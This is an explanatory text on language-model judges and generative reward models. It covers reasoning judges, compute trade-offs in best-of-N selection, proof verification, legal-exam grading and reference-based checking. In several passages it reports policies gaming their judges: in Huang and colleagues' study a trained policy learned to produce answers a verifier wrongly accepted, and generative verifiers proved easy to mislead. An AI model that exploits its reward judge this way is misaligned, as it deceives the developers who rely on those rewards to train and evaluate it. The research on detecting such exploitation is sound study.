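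Whitehouse and colleagues trained the judge J1 on only 22,000 pairs of answers. In the 5,000 pairs for mathematics problems, the worse answer had a wrong final result. For the 17,000 pairs based on ordinary user requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, so the worse answer didn't quite fit the original request. J1 received a reward when it picked the better answer.

Much of J1-70B's advantage over its base model may come from general reasoning ability. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output, but not trained as a judge, scored 71.1% on PPE Correctness, only 1.8 points below J1-70B. *ReasonGRM* shows the importance of general reasoning ability more clearly. Its base model, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, already scored 97.5% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, and Chen and colleagues' three stages of judge training raised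 this to only 98.7%. On RM-Bench, the trained judge scored 86.3%, compared with 83.9% for the best version of RM-R1.

Telling the judge to write criteria adds little on these tasks. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the smaller J1 judge with two different prompts. The version asked only to think scored 59.2% on PPE Correctness, and the version asked to plan the evaluation before carrying it out scored 58.9%. In the RM-R1 experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 86.3% to 94.4%. Accuracy was 94.2% with an added instruction to write rubrics, and rose to 96.3% when the judge also sorted tasks into chat and reasoning.

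The length of the reasoning also matters. Chen and colleagues trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge with reasoning limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and its average accuracy on three benchmarks rose clearly with the limit. Each version used the same limit in training and testing, so the gain could come from longer reasoning during training, during judging, or both. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports a similar rise when the limit applies only during judging.

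The strongest judges tested in 2026 score higher still. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 72.3% across the two halves of PPE in Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, while Gemini-3-Flash scored 76.4% on the whole benchmark in the *Beyond Length Scaling* comparison. On JudgeBench, the 30-billion-parameter judge trained on human reasons scored 82.0%, compared with 68.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 60.0% for J1-70B. These comparisons are rough because the research teams may have scored the benchmarks differently.

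It is less clear how well reasoning judges assess agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, often with tools. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes this use as under-explored. It criticises earlier methods for giving each step only a number, which a policy can learn to exploit and which doesn't explain how to correct flawed reasoning.

### Reasoning only where the judge is uncertain

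Reasoning at length about every pair wastes compute if a short critique would settle many of them. E-GRM, the method Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reason Only When Needed*, generates several short outputs in parallel and writes out a longer chain of reasoning only if their answers differ. A small additional model then scores the chains, much as the meta reward model scores critiques.

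Xue and colleagues report that this substantially reduces computation and improves accuracy on several reasoning benchmarks. The saving is plausible because agreement often indicates an easy question, but agreement can also come from a shared mistake. If a judge is wrong about a pair 95% of the time, five independent short judgments will all be wrong in 77% of cases. The method would then stop early on an error that voting can't repair but longer reasoning might.

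A developer could reduce this risk by also having the model reason at length on a random sample of the pairs where its short judgments agree. If the longer reasoning often overturns those judgments, agreement is a poor signal for that kind of task.

### More solutions or more judging

In best-of-N selection, a developer can spend computation on more solutions or on more judgments of each one. Let S be the number of solutions, V the number of judgments per solution and λ the cost of a judgment relative to that of a solution. The total cost, measured in solutions, is

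S × (1 + λV).

If a judgment takes as much compute as a solution, a budget equal to 64 solutions allows 32 solutions with one judgment each, 16 with three, or 8 with seven. Longer reasoning by the judge raises λ, the compute for one judgment relative to one solution, so fewer solutions fit into the same budget.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) studies how to divide the budget between generating solutions and judging them when a generative reward model selects the answer. It finds that the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of judgments per solution. If this compares growth exponents, as is usual for such scaling laws, doubling the judgments per solution should go with roughly three to four times as many solutions.

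This makes sense because the first few judgments remove most of the random error and later ones mostly repeat the same verdict, while a new solution may be the first correct one. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, for example, extra judging added little. A 32-billion-parameter judge chose among eight solutions to each problem from MATH by comparing them in pairs. Its choices were right 90.3% of the time when it compared every pair once, and 90.5% when it voted eight times on each pair. A knockout tournament with single votes, which needs 7 comparisons instead of 28, reached 90.0%.

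The best way to divide compute between generating solutions and judging them depends on the judge and the problem. If the policy finds the right answer in most attempts, generating more solutions adds little, and the main difficulty is picking a correct one. More judging can't help with a problem the policy almost never solves until it produces a correct solution.

### The ceiling on resampling

With a perfect judge, a developer could keep generating solutions until one passed. But the available checks in coding and reasoning, such as unit tests and language-model judges, accept some wrong solutions, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) pointed out early on.

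The judge from the previous section accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. When a policy solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, only 12% of the solutions the judge accepts are right. The system returns the first solution that the judge accepts.

| Maximum number of attempts | At least one attempt is right | The judge accepts an attempt | An accepted solution is right |
|---|---|---|---|
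| 1 | 5% | 33% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 98% | 12% |
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% | 12% |

With 100 attempts, the policy almost certainly produces a correct solution, but the system usually returns a wrong one first. More attempts make the system more likely to return a solution, but they don't make that solution more reliable. Picking the highest-scoring solution instead of the first acceptable one helps only if correct solutions score higher than the most convincing wrong ones. More attempts are also likely to produce a more convincing wrong solution.

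Repeated judging can raise this ceiling only if the false acceptances are random. Suppose each vote independently has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong solution and an 80% chance of accepting a right one. With a majority of three votes, 18% of accepted solutions are right, and with 31 votes, about 85% are. But if the judge gives each solution the same verdict every time, still accepting 30% of wrong solutions and 80% of right ones, the figure stays at 12% for any number of votes. DeepSeek-GRM gains little from voting on PPE Correctness, which suggests that its errors on questions with a correct answer are closer to fixed than random.

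A better judge can raise the achievable accuracy much further. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, several judges chose from the same 32 solutions to each problem. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o chose a correct solution 56.9% of the time, while the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge did so 89.8% of the time. On graduate-level science, the figures were 46.3% and 61.1%, and five votes per comparison raised the reasoning judge's accuracy to 64.3%.

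In another experiment, the same judge provided the rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter policy on questions without known answers. For each question, the policy wrote eight solutions, the judge compared each one with four others, and a rating system like the one used in chess turned the wins and losses into rewards. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA rose steadily during training. A judge that gets a third of the GPQA pairs wrong can therefore still provide a useful training signal, at least for a policy much smaller than itself.

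## Judging proofs and long derivations

A judge has to check that every step of a proof follows from what came before, because a single gap makes the proof invalid. It can't just work out the result and compare, as it can when a problem has a final answer, because a proof problem already states the conclusion.

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n. A valid proof is that n² + n equals n × (n + 1), and one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even. An invalid proof is that n = 1, 2 and 3 give 2, 6 and 12, so the result is always even. The conclusion is true, but the same reasoning would "prove" that n² + n + 41 is always prime. That claim holds for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41.

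Language models often reach right answers through invalid steps. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had experts check the reasoning behind correct final answers to competition problems. When answers counted only if the reasoning was valid, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, although the two models had found similar numbers of right answers. Smaller models seem to do worse. For *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Xie, Zhao and colleagues had a language model check about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B step by step. It found at least one wrong step in 194 of the 388 solutions with the right answer.

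### How missed errors add up

Suppose a proof has n steps and each step is wrong with probability e. A judge overlooks a wrong step with probability m, never objects to a sound step, and accepts the proof if it has no objections. If all these errors and oversights are independent, then

share of proofs that are valid = (1 − e)ⁿ

share of proofs that the judge accepts = (1 − e + e × m)ⁿ

and dividing the first by the second gives the share of accepted proofs that are valid. The table uses e = 5% and m = 20%, so the chance that any given step contains an overlooked error is only 1%.

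| Steps | Valid proofs | Accepted proofs | Accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 30 | 21% | 29% | 73% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 35% |

The assumption that a judge misses each error independently is doubtful, because one misunderstanding can spoil several steps, and a judge that shares it will probably overlook all of them. If the errors are unrelated, a proof with many of them is easy to reject. For example, a judge that accepts a proof with one wrong step 20% of the time would accept a proof with two wrong steps 4% of the time. The hardest flawed proof to reject is a long one with a single error.

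False objections add up too. A judge that objects to 1% of sound steps will reject a valid 100-step proof 63% of the time.

### Separate judges for separate errors

One way to make the judge's task easier is to have it look for one kind of error at a time. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) does this for IneqMath, a benchmark of Olympiad-level inequalities. Each problem asks for the best constant in an inequality or the right relation between two expressions. For example, a problem might ask for the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b (the answer is 2). The final answer is easy to check, but a solution counts as correct only if its reasoning is also sound.

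The researchers first had a single general-purpose model assess each solution as a whole. Its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. The researchers then wrote five judges with narrower tasks.

| Judge | What it checks | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the result equals the known one | 100% | 1.00 |
| Toy case | General claims that rest only on examples | 91% | 0.91 |
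| Logical gap | Missing or unjustified steps | 96% | 0.96 |
| Approximation | Rounded numbers where the proof needs exact ones | 96% | 0.96 |
| Computation | Arithmetic | 71% | 0.80 |

The five specialised judges have an average F1 score of 0.93, or 0.91 without the final-answer judge, which has a known result to compare with. Comparing them with the general judge is somewhat unfair, because each specialised judge answers one question, while the general judge had to be right about all of them at once. A solution has to pass all five judges, so one judge's mistake can make the combined verdict wrong, and the average of their separate scores doesn't measure how often that happens.

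The computation judge is the weakest, although it turns the arithmetic into Python code and runs it. Its recall is 98% and its precision 68%. A positive verdict probably means "no arithmetic error", because this judge later objected to only 7% of solutions in the main test. If so, it caught only about a third of the solutions that had such errors. Sheng and colleagues also found disagreements in cases that require an expert's deeper understanding of the argument. No judge is dedicated to errors outside the four categories of reasoning flaw, such as applying a theorem where its conditions don't hold.

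Most models lost more than half of their score under these judges. Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of the 200 test problems but passed all five judges on only 6.0%. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%. The newer o3 lost less, falling from 37.0% to 21.0%. The logical-gap judge rejected 85% of solutions on average across 29 models.

### Pass or fail, compared with expert verdicts

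Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen experts, all of whom had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. When two experts graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each expert errs independently with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so p is about 5%.

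On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% with a majority vote over five runs. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge such proofs as well as people do. That seems fair for pass-or-fail verdicts on competition problems, since the human and model figures both measure agreement with one human label. Weaker judges did badly. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% a judge would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the proofs were correct.

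Adding a reference solution to the prompt barely helped. GPT-5 scored 89.0% with one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 85.4% to 82.7%. The largest gain was 4.7 points, for an 8-billion-parameter model. References had helped DeepSeek-GRM far more on questions with a final answer. Agreement with the reference is a weaker guide for proofs, because a valid proof can take a different route and a flawed one can depart from the reference at only one step.

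Most of the judges were also less accurate on their own proofs than on others. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with about 85% to 88% of those by other models. This matters because only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often a judge accepts something wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) measures this for individual steps. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They counted a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

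For each of 29 judges, the researchers give the balanced accuracy A and the harmonic mean F of the true positive and true negative rates. The two rates are then

A ± √(A × (A − F)).

The table gives the results of this calculation for five judges.

| Judge | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97% | 63% |
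| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% |

GPT-5 was the best judge, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. The weakest judges approved almost everything. Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model, accepted two faulty steps, for example. One, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, generalized an equation after establishing it at a single point. The other, written by Claude Sonnet 4, left out a case in a proof by cases.

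Pandit and colleagues are optimistic about future judges because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 usually judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is easy to achieve, because a judge that accepts every step is already right about the share of steps that are correct, and a judge that rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones will do better.

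### Grades for partial solutions

Competitions usually grade proofs from 0 to 7, which is harder for judges than deciding between pass and fail. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduces IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written solutions that experts graded on this scale. The judge gets only the problem and the solution, and must label the solution correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The four classes are about equally common, so guessing would score about 25%. The best model, o3, scored 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.3%.

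The same researchers built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a reference solution and grading guidelines in its prompt. When each model's grades were averaged over 30 problems, the grader's averages had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with those of experts. In an average, grades that are too high offset grades that are too low, so the grader may be good enough to rank models while its grade for a single proof remains unreliable. This matters for reinforcement learning, where the policy receives a separate reward for each proof.

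By contrast, comparing final answers with a known result is nearly a solved problem. When Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this, it accepted only 1 of 275 wrong answers.

More recent models still fall short of experts on partial credit. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took the official-style solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted subtle errors, each designed to cost a certain number of points. This gave them 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. They measured agreement with the quadratic weighted kappa:

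κ = 1 − (sum of squared differences between the two graders) / (the same sum expected by chance).

Two experts reached a kappa of 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model without them reached 0.53.

Most of the models with detailed results scored too high. With a majority vote over 16 runs, Kimi-K2.5 scored about 2.2 points too high on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.6 too low. The maximum score is 7, so a difference of 2 points can separate a failed attempt from a promising one.

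Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model write a defence of every grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair the defended grades are. An algorithm directs more of these ratings to the grades that look most promising or have had few ratings so far. Compared with a majority vote using the best of three existing prompts, this raised the kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which exist for competitions but rarely for new mathematics. All of these figures are rough because they come from only 48 solutions.

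Reference proofs don't prevent false acceptances either. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive judges a reference proof and a rubric for each of the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench. When a solution had to pass all three judges, experts had also passed 85.5% of the accepted solutions, so about one in seven was wrong. On a sample of 200 solutions, two of the three judges did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by a statistical test, so paying for a stronger judge may not help much.

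### Research-level proofs

Model judges seem less reliable on research mathematics, though the samples are smaller. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests whether models can prove lemmas, the intermediate results in mathematical papers. Mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted and found 67% to 83% of them correct, depending on which model had written the proofs. With only 10 to 20 proofs per model, the true range could be wider.

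The same study had the judge give a verdict on each step and accept a proof only if every step passed. The judge became stricter, but tended to reject proofs over imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore.

On graduate-level graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) reports mostly moderate agreement between a model judge and three experts. On one topic, the judge and the experts agreed that all five tested models failed, but the experts blamed hallucinations and the judge blamed a wrong algorithm. *GTBench* suggests that the judge has trouble noticing subtle errors in definitions. GPT-5's overall score was nearly the same under the judge (82%) and the experts (81%), but as with the Olympiad grader, similar averages don't mean that the individual verdicts agree.

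Checking whether a method has found an error in a paper is easier than checking whether it has explained the error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method that locates known errors in mathematics papers better than its baseline. In that test, a prediction counts as right if it names a place inside the marked location, such as a proposition within a faulty theorem, so a method can get credit without identifying what is wrong there.

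### Training a judge to raise real objections

The strongest results for judging without a reference solution come from a model trained on expert assessments of its objections. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a generative reward model for proofs, which they call a verifier, and used it to train a policy that writes proofs. The verifier lists the problems it finds and then gives one of three scores:

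- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof;
- **0.5** for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions;
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. When the verifier's output had the right format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's.

This reward has the same gap as DeepSeek-GRM's training. A verifier that gives a flawed proof 0 points receives the full reward even if it has made up the error. The researchers therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these scores. It checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the verdict. The verifier's reward then became

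(1 − |s′ − s|) × q,

where q is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. The right score for an invented reason now earns nothing. DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model learned only from whether a verdict was right, while the meta-verifier learned from experts who had read the reasons.

The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The rise is weak evidence that the analyses improved, because the verifier was trained to raise the meta-verifier's scores.

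The policy writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own proof. Its reward is

0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × score of the assessment,

and the assessment scores well only if it agrees with the verifier and gives real reasons. A policy that presents a fatally flawed proof as perfect earns 0. If it describes the flaw accurately instead, it earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Admitting an error therefore pays better than hiding it, but fixing it pays best.

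As the policy improved, its remaining errors became harder to find. To label new proofs, Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each one many times and the meta-verifier check every objection. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or full marks if no objection held up. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling.

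Unlike a majority vote, this procedure lets a few confirmed objections outweigh any number of analyses that found nothing, so it can catch an error that a single analysis seldom finds. If each of 64 independent analyses has a 2% chance of raising a false objection, a valid proof will draw at least one in 73% of cases, so the objections need checking. The procedure still misses errors that the verifier never detects.

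In its most intensive search, the system started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs independently of the verifier, so these results are good evidence that such a verifier can guide a policy to valid proofs. They are weaker evidence of how often it accepts invalid ones, because the mathematicians graded only the highest-scoring proofs for 24 competition problems.

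### Rewards for single steps

A score for a whole solution gives every step in it the same reward. Xie and colleagues analysed solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a right answer were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer were right. Ordinary training would reinforce those wrong steps and discourage those right ones.

Their method, Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards, ties each criterion to a step. For each training problem, GPT-5 writes several solutions, a check against the known answer separates the right ones from the wrong ones, and GPT-5 turns the differences into criteria. Some criteria describe good practice, some describe known mistakes and others describe optional extras such as a second way of checking the result. During training, a judge decides which criteria apply and to which step of the policy's solution. Good practice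 and extras raise the step's reward d, and mistakes lower it. The advantage for every word in step k is then

advantage from the final answer + (d − mean of d for step k) / (standard deviation of d for step k),

where the mean and standard deviation come from step k of the other solutions to the same problem as well as this one.

Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks with this method and 69.0% with an ordinary rubric reward. Qwen3-32B averaged 75.8% and 73.1%. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, the share of responses with a right answer and only sound steps rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) to 46.7% (14 of 30), a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence on repetition is stronger. In 960 responses, the share that kept repeating or rechecking earlier steps fell from 48.1% to 26.5%.

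Xie and colleagues go too far when they write that a policy can no longer raise its overall advantage by exploiting the rubric, because the step rewards still count towards the total. The comparison between solutions is also crude, since the third step of one may do something quite different from the third step of another.

The method depends heavily on its judge, GPT-OSS-20B. If the judge misses an incorrect step, that step may keep its reward, and if it attributes a mistake to a correct step, the policy learns to avoid that step. On Hard2Verify, GPT-OSS-20B had a balanced accuracy of only 75% on single steps, although the problems were harder and it had no criteria to guide it. Xie and colleagues report that the method also works with another judge. In their experiments, the known final answer limits the damage from the judge's mistakes. A proof has no final answer, so a version of the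 method for proofs would have to rely on the judge alone.

### Formal proofs

With a formal proof, a program checks the steps so the language model doesn't have to. Both the statement and the proof are written in a formal language such as Lean, and the program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Fluent wording doesn't affect the check, and unless the program has a bug, an error is no more likely to slip through in a thousand steps than in ten.

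Lean only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what the author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that no fraction has a square of 2 but mistakenly writes the statement for whole numbers. Lean will accept a correct proof that no whole number has a square of 2, a far easier result. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion can be proved from an assumption such as "x is greater than 3 and less than 2", and Lean will accept the proof.

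Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original claim. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. But if a language model makes the comparison, it is again acting as a judge and can miss a subtle error in a definition.

Models have also been worse at writing formal proofs than proofs in ordinary language. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues reported that the best formal model they considered solved less than 19% of PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems. Human graders accepted almost 83% of the proofs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in ordinary language for 114 of the problems. Seed-Prover, a more elaborate formal system, reached 50% in the same year, so the gap was already narrowing.

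Only some of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 come with a Lean version. For those, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript and whether the Lean proof covers the whole theorem. For the others, someone needs to check the argument step by step. A language model can help find errors, but if it accepts incorrect proofs nearly as often as in *LemmaBench*, a proof passing its check isn't enough to establish a new theorem.

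## Expert subjects, reference answers and tools

No program can check a legal opinion or a diagnosis the way Lean checks a formal proof. Judging them takes expert knowledge, and a judge that lacks it depends on the developer to supply a reference answer, criteria written by experts, a list of known errors, or tools such as code execution and search.

### A legal exam with two sets of marks

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam, taken by lawyers, consists of a multiple-choice test and a written judgment on a set case. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and they could draw on a database of statutes and past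 rulings. The official examining committee marked the three written judgments. GPT-4o then also marked them, with the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

In each cell of the table, the committee's mark comes first and GPT-4o's second.

| Category | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
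| Analysis of the facts | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total out of 100 | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

To pass, a candidate needs 50 points and no fundamental errors, so all three models failed. GPT-4o gave each of them at least 85 points. It also ranked Claude's judgment first and put Bielik's only five points behind, although the committee considered Bielik's far worse than the other two.

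The committee and GPT-4o gave fairly similar marks for language but very different marks for law. For the judgment that GPT-4.1 wrote, legal provisions and the analysis of the facts account for 50 of the 51 points between their totals. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist and, in GPT-4.1's text, a legal problem that the case didn't contain. GPT-4o overlooked most of these weaknesses and commented mainly on surface features. The examiners admitted that they too had found the texts convincing at first and saw the errors only on closer reading.

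GPT-4o had the correct analysis in its prompt, so limited knowledge of Polish procurement law can't fully explain its mistakes. A careful reader without legal training could probably have noticed that a judgment dealt with a different issue from the one in the analysis.

The study covers only three texts and one judge, a model from 2024. The committee also knew that language models had written the judgments. Its members said this made no difference because the texts were so much worse than human ones, but they may not be able to tell. The committee marked jointly, so the marks don't show how much individual examiners would have disagreed. Still, neither bias nor ordinary disagreement is likely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

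Language models did much better at a narrower legal task. Karp and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer yes-or-no questions about the formal side of 101 cases, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal. It was right 98.6% of the time on average. This figure somewhat overstates the model's ability, because on some questions nearly all cases have the same answer. Still, the result suggests that a model can check whether a document contains a particular fact long before it can check whether the document applies the law correctly.

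### Comparing short answers with a reference

GPT-4o is a much better judge when the reference is a short answer instead of a legal analysis. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Each question had a reference answer and two model-written answers, one that human annotators had marked right and one they had marked wrong. The judge saw one answer at a time and had to decide whether it matched the reference.

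For a harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, the researchers chose 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two.

| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained for this task | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Math-Verify, a program with fixed rules | 67.0% | 76.0% |

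On the hard set, 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scores barely higher. The low scores of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B are less informative, because both were among the five models the researchers used to pick the hard cases. At most three of the five could be right on any case, which limits the five models' average to about 60%.

Accuracy also depends on the type of answer. On the hard set, GPT-OSS-120B judged 92.6% of multiple-choice answers correctly, but only 80.7% of algebraic expressions. Comparing two expressions can itself be a small mathematical problem. For example, (x² − 1)/(x − 1) equals x + 1 everywhere except at x = 1, where the fraction is undefined, so whether the two count as the same answer depends on the question.

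Yan and colleagues also observed that when larger models erred, they tended to accept wrong answers, which does more harm in training than rejecting right ones. If GPT-OSS-120B's 95.9% accuracy on the standard set applies equally to right and wrong answers, and only 5% of a policy's answers are right, about 45% of the answers the judge accepts will be wrong.

### Fixed rules or a model

A program with fixed rules, such as Math-Verify, needs less compute than a model and almost never accepts a wrong answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three such programs on answers to problems from four mathematical datasets. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs rejected about 14% of right answers on average, and about 22% on one of the harder datasets. On general science questions, Math-Verify recognised only 47% of right answers.

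Such programs can fail to match equivalent answers, such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Huang and colleagues found that these programs reject more correct answers from stronger models, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match by rules.

GPT-4o labeled each answer in these tests by comparing it with the reference. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.93. Two experts who graded flawed Olympiad proofs in Ospanov and colleagues' study reached only 0.76 on a related measure. GPT-4o is therefore reliable at deciding whether two mathematical results match, even though it gave 85 points to a legal judgment worth 8.

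A developer can combine rules with a model by having the model check only the answers that the rules reject. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with rules alone and to 57.3% with the combination. The combination lengthened training by about a quarter. On general science, where the rules reject more correct answers, it scored 3.6 points higher than rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly concludes that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

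A policy can learn to exploit a model-based verifier. Huang and colleagues gave a small verifier extra training, after which it recovered 62% of wrongly rejected answers, up from 49%, and its acceptances were more accurate. But a policy trained with this verifier reached only 55.6%, because it had learned to write answers that the verifier wrongly accepted. Higher accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward for training.

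In further tests, verifiers that write out their reasoning were easy to mislead, while those that output only a verdict were much more robust. Generative judges are therefore especially easy to mislead, even when they are given the right answer. Scores from a more reliable judge can show when this happens during training, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

### When the reference is wrong

A judge that compares answers with a reference will follow the reference even when it is wrong. If the answer key for the counting problem lists 37 instead of 33, the judge rejects the correct solution and accepts the flawed one. DeepSeek-GRM's 91.6% accuracy with references probably depends just as much on the references being correct.

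How much harm this does in training depends on whether the policy ever reaches the wrong result itself. Suppose that the policy makes eight attempts, six of which end in 33 and two in 37, and that an attempt earns 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, computes these advantages:

- each attempt that ends in 37: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73
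- each attempt that ends in 33: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58

The policy learns the mistake. If the key listed 41 instead and none of the eight attempts reached 41, they would all earn 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the question. So the most harmful errors in an answer key are the ones that models also tend to make.

This is a particular risk when a model has written the references, since models often make the same mistakes.

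A developer can look for wrong reference answers in questions where most attempts agree with each other but not with the key. If six attempts gave 33 and the key was 37, that would be a good reason to have a person check the question, but not enough to change the key automatically, because the attempts may share an error.

### Criteria written by experts

A reference answer works best for questions with a single short result. For longer answers, experts can write criteria for what a good answer must contain, as physicians did for HealthBench. If a criterion states the safe dose of a drug, for example, the judge doesn't have to know it. Such criteria improved judging in RubricBench and training on HealthBench.

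Liu and Wang provide further evidence from ReVeR, a pair of 4-billion-parameter models they built, in which one model writes criteria and the other judges. They compared ReVeR's criteria with those the experts wrote for RubricBench. On instruction-following tasks, one version of ReVeR chose the better answer in 37% of pairs when its rubric contained none of the experts' criteria, 64% when it contained two and 72% when it contained three. On chat tasks, the number of expert criteria made no clear difference. There were only 123 instruction-following tasks, and those where more criteria matched may also have been easier to judge.

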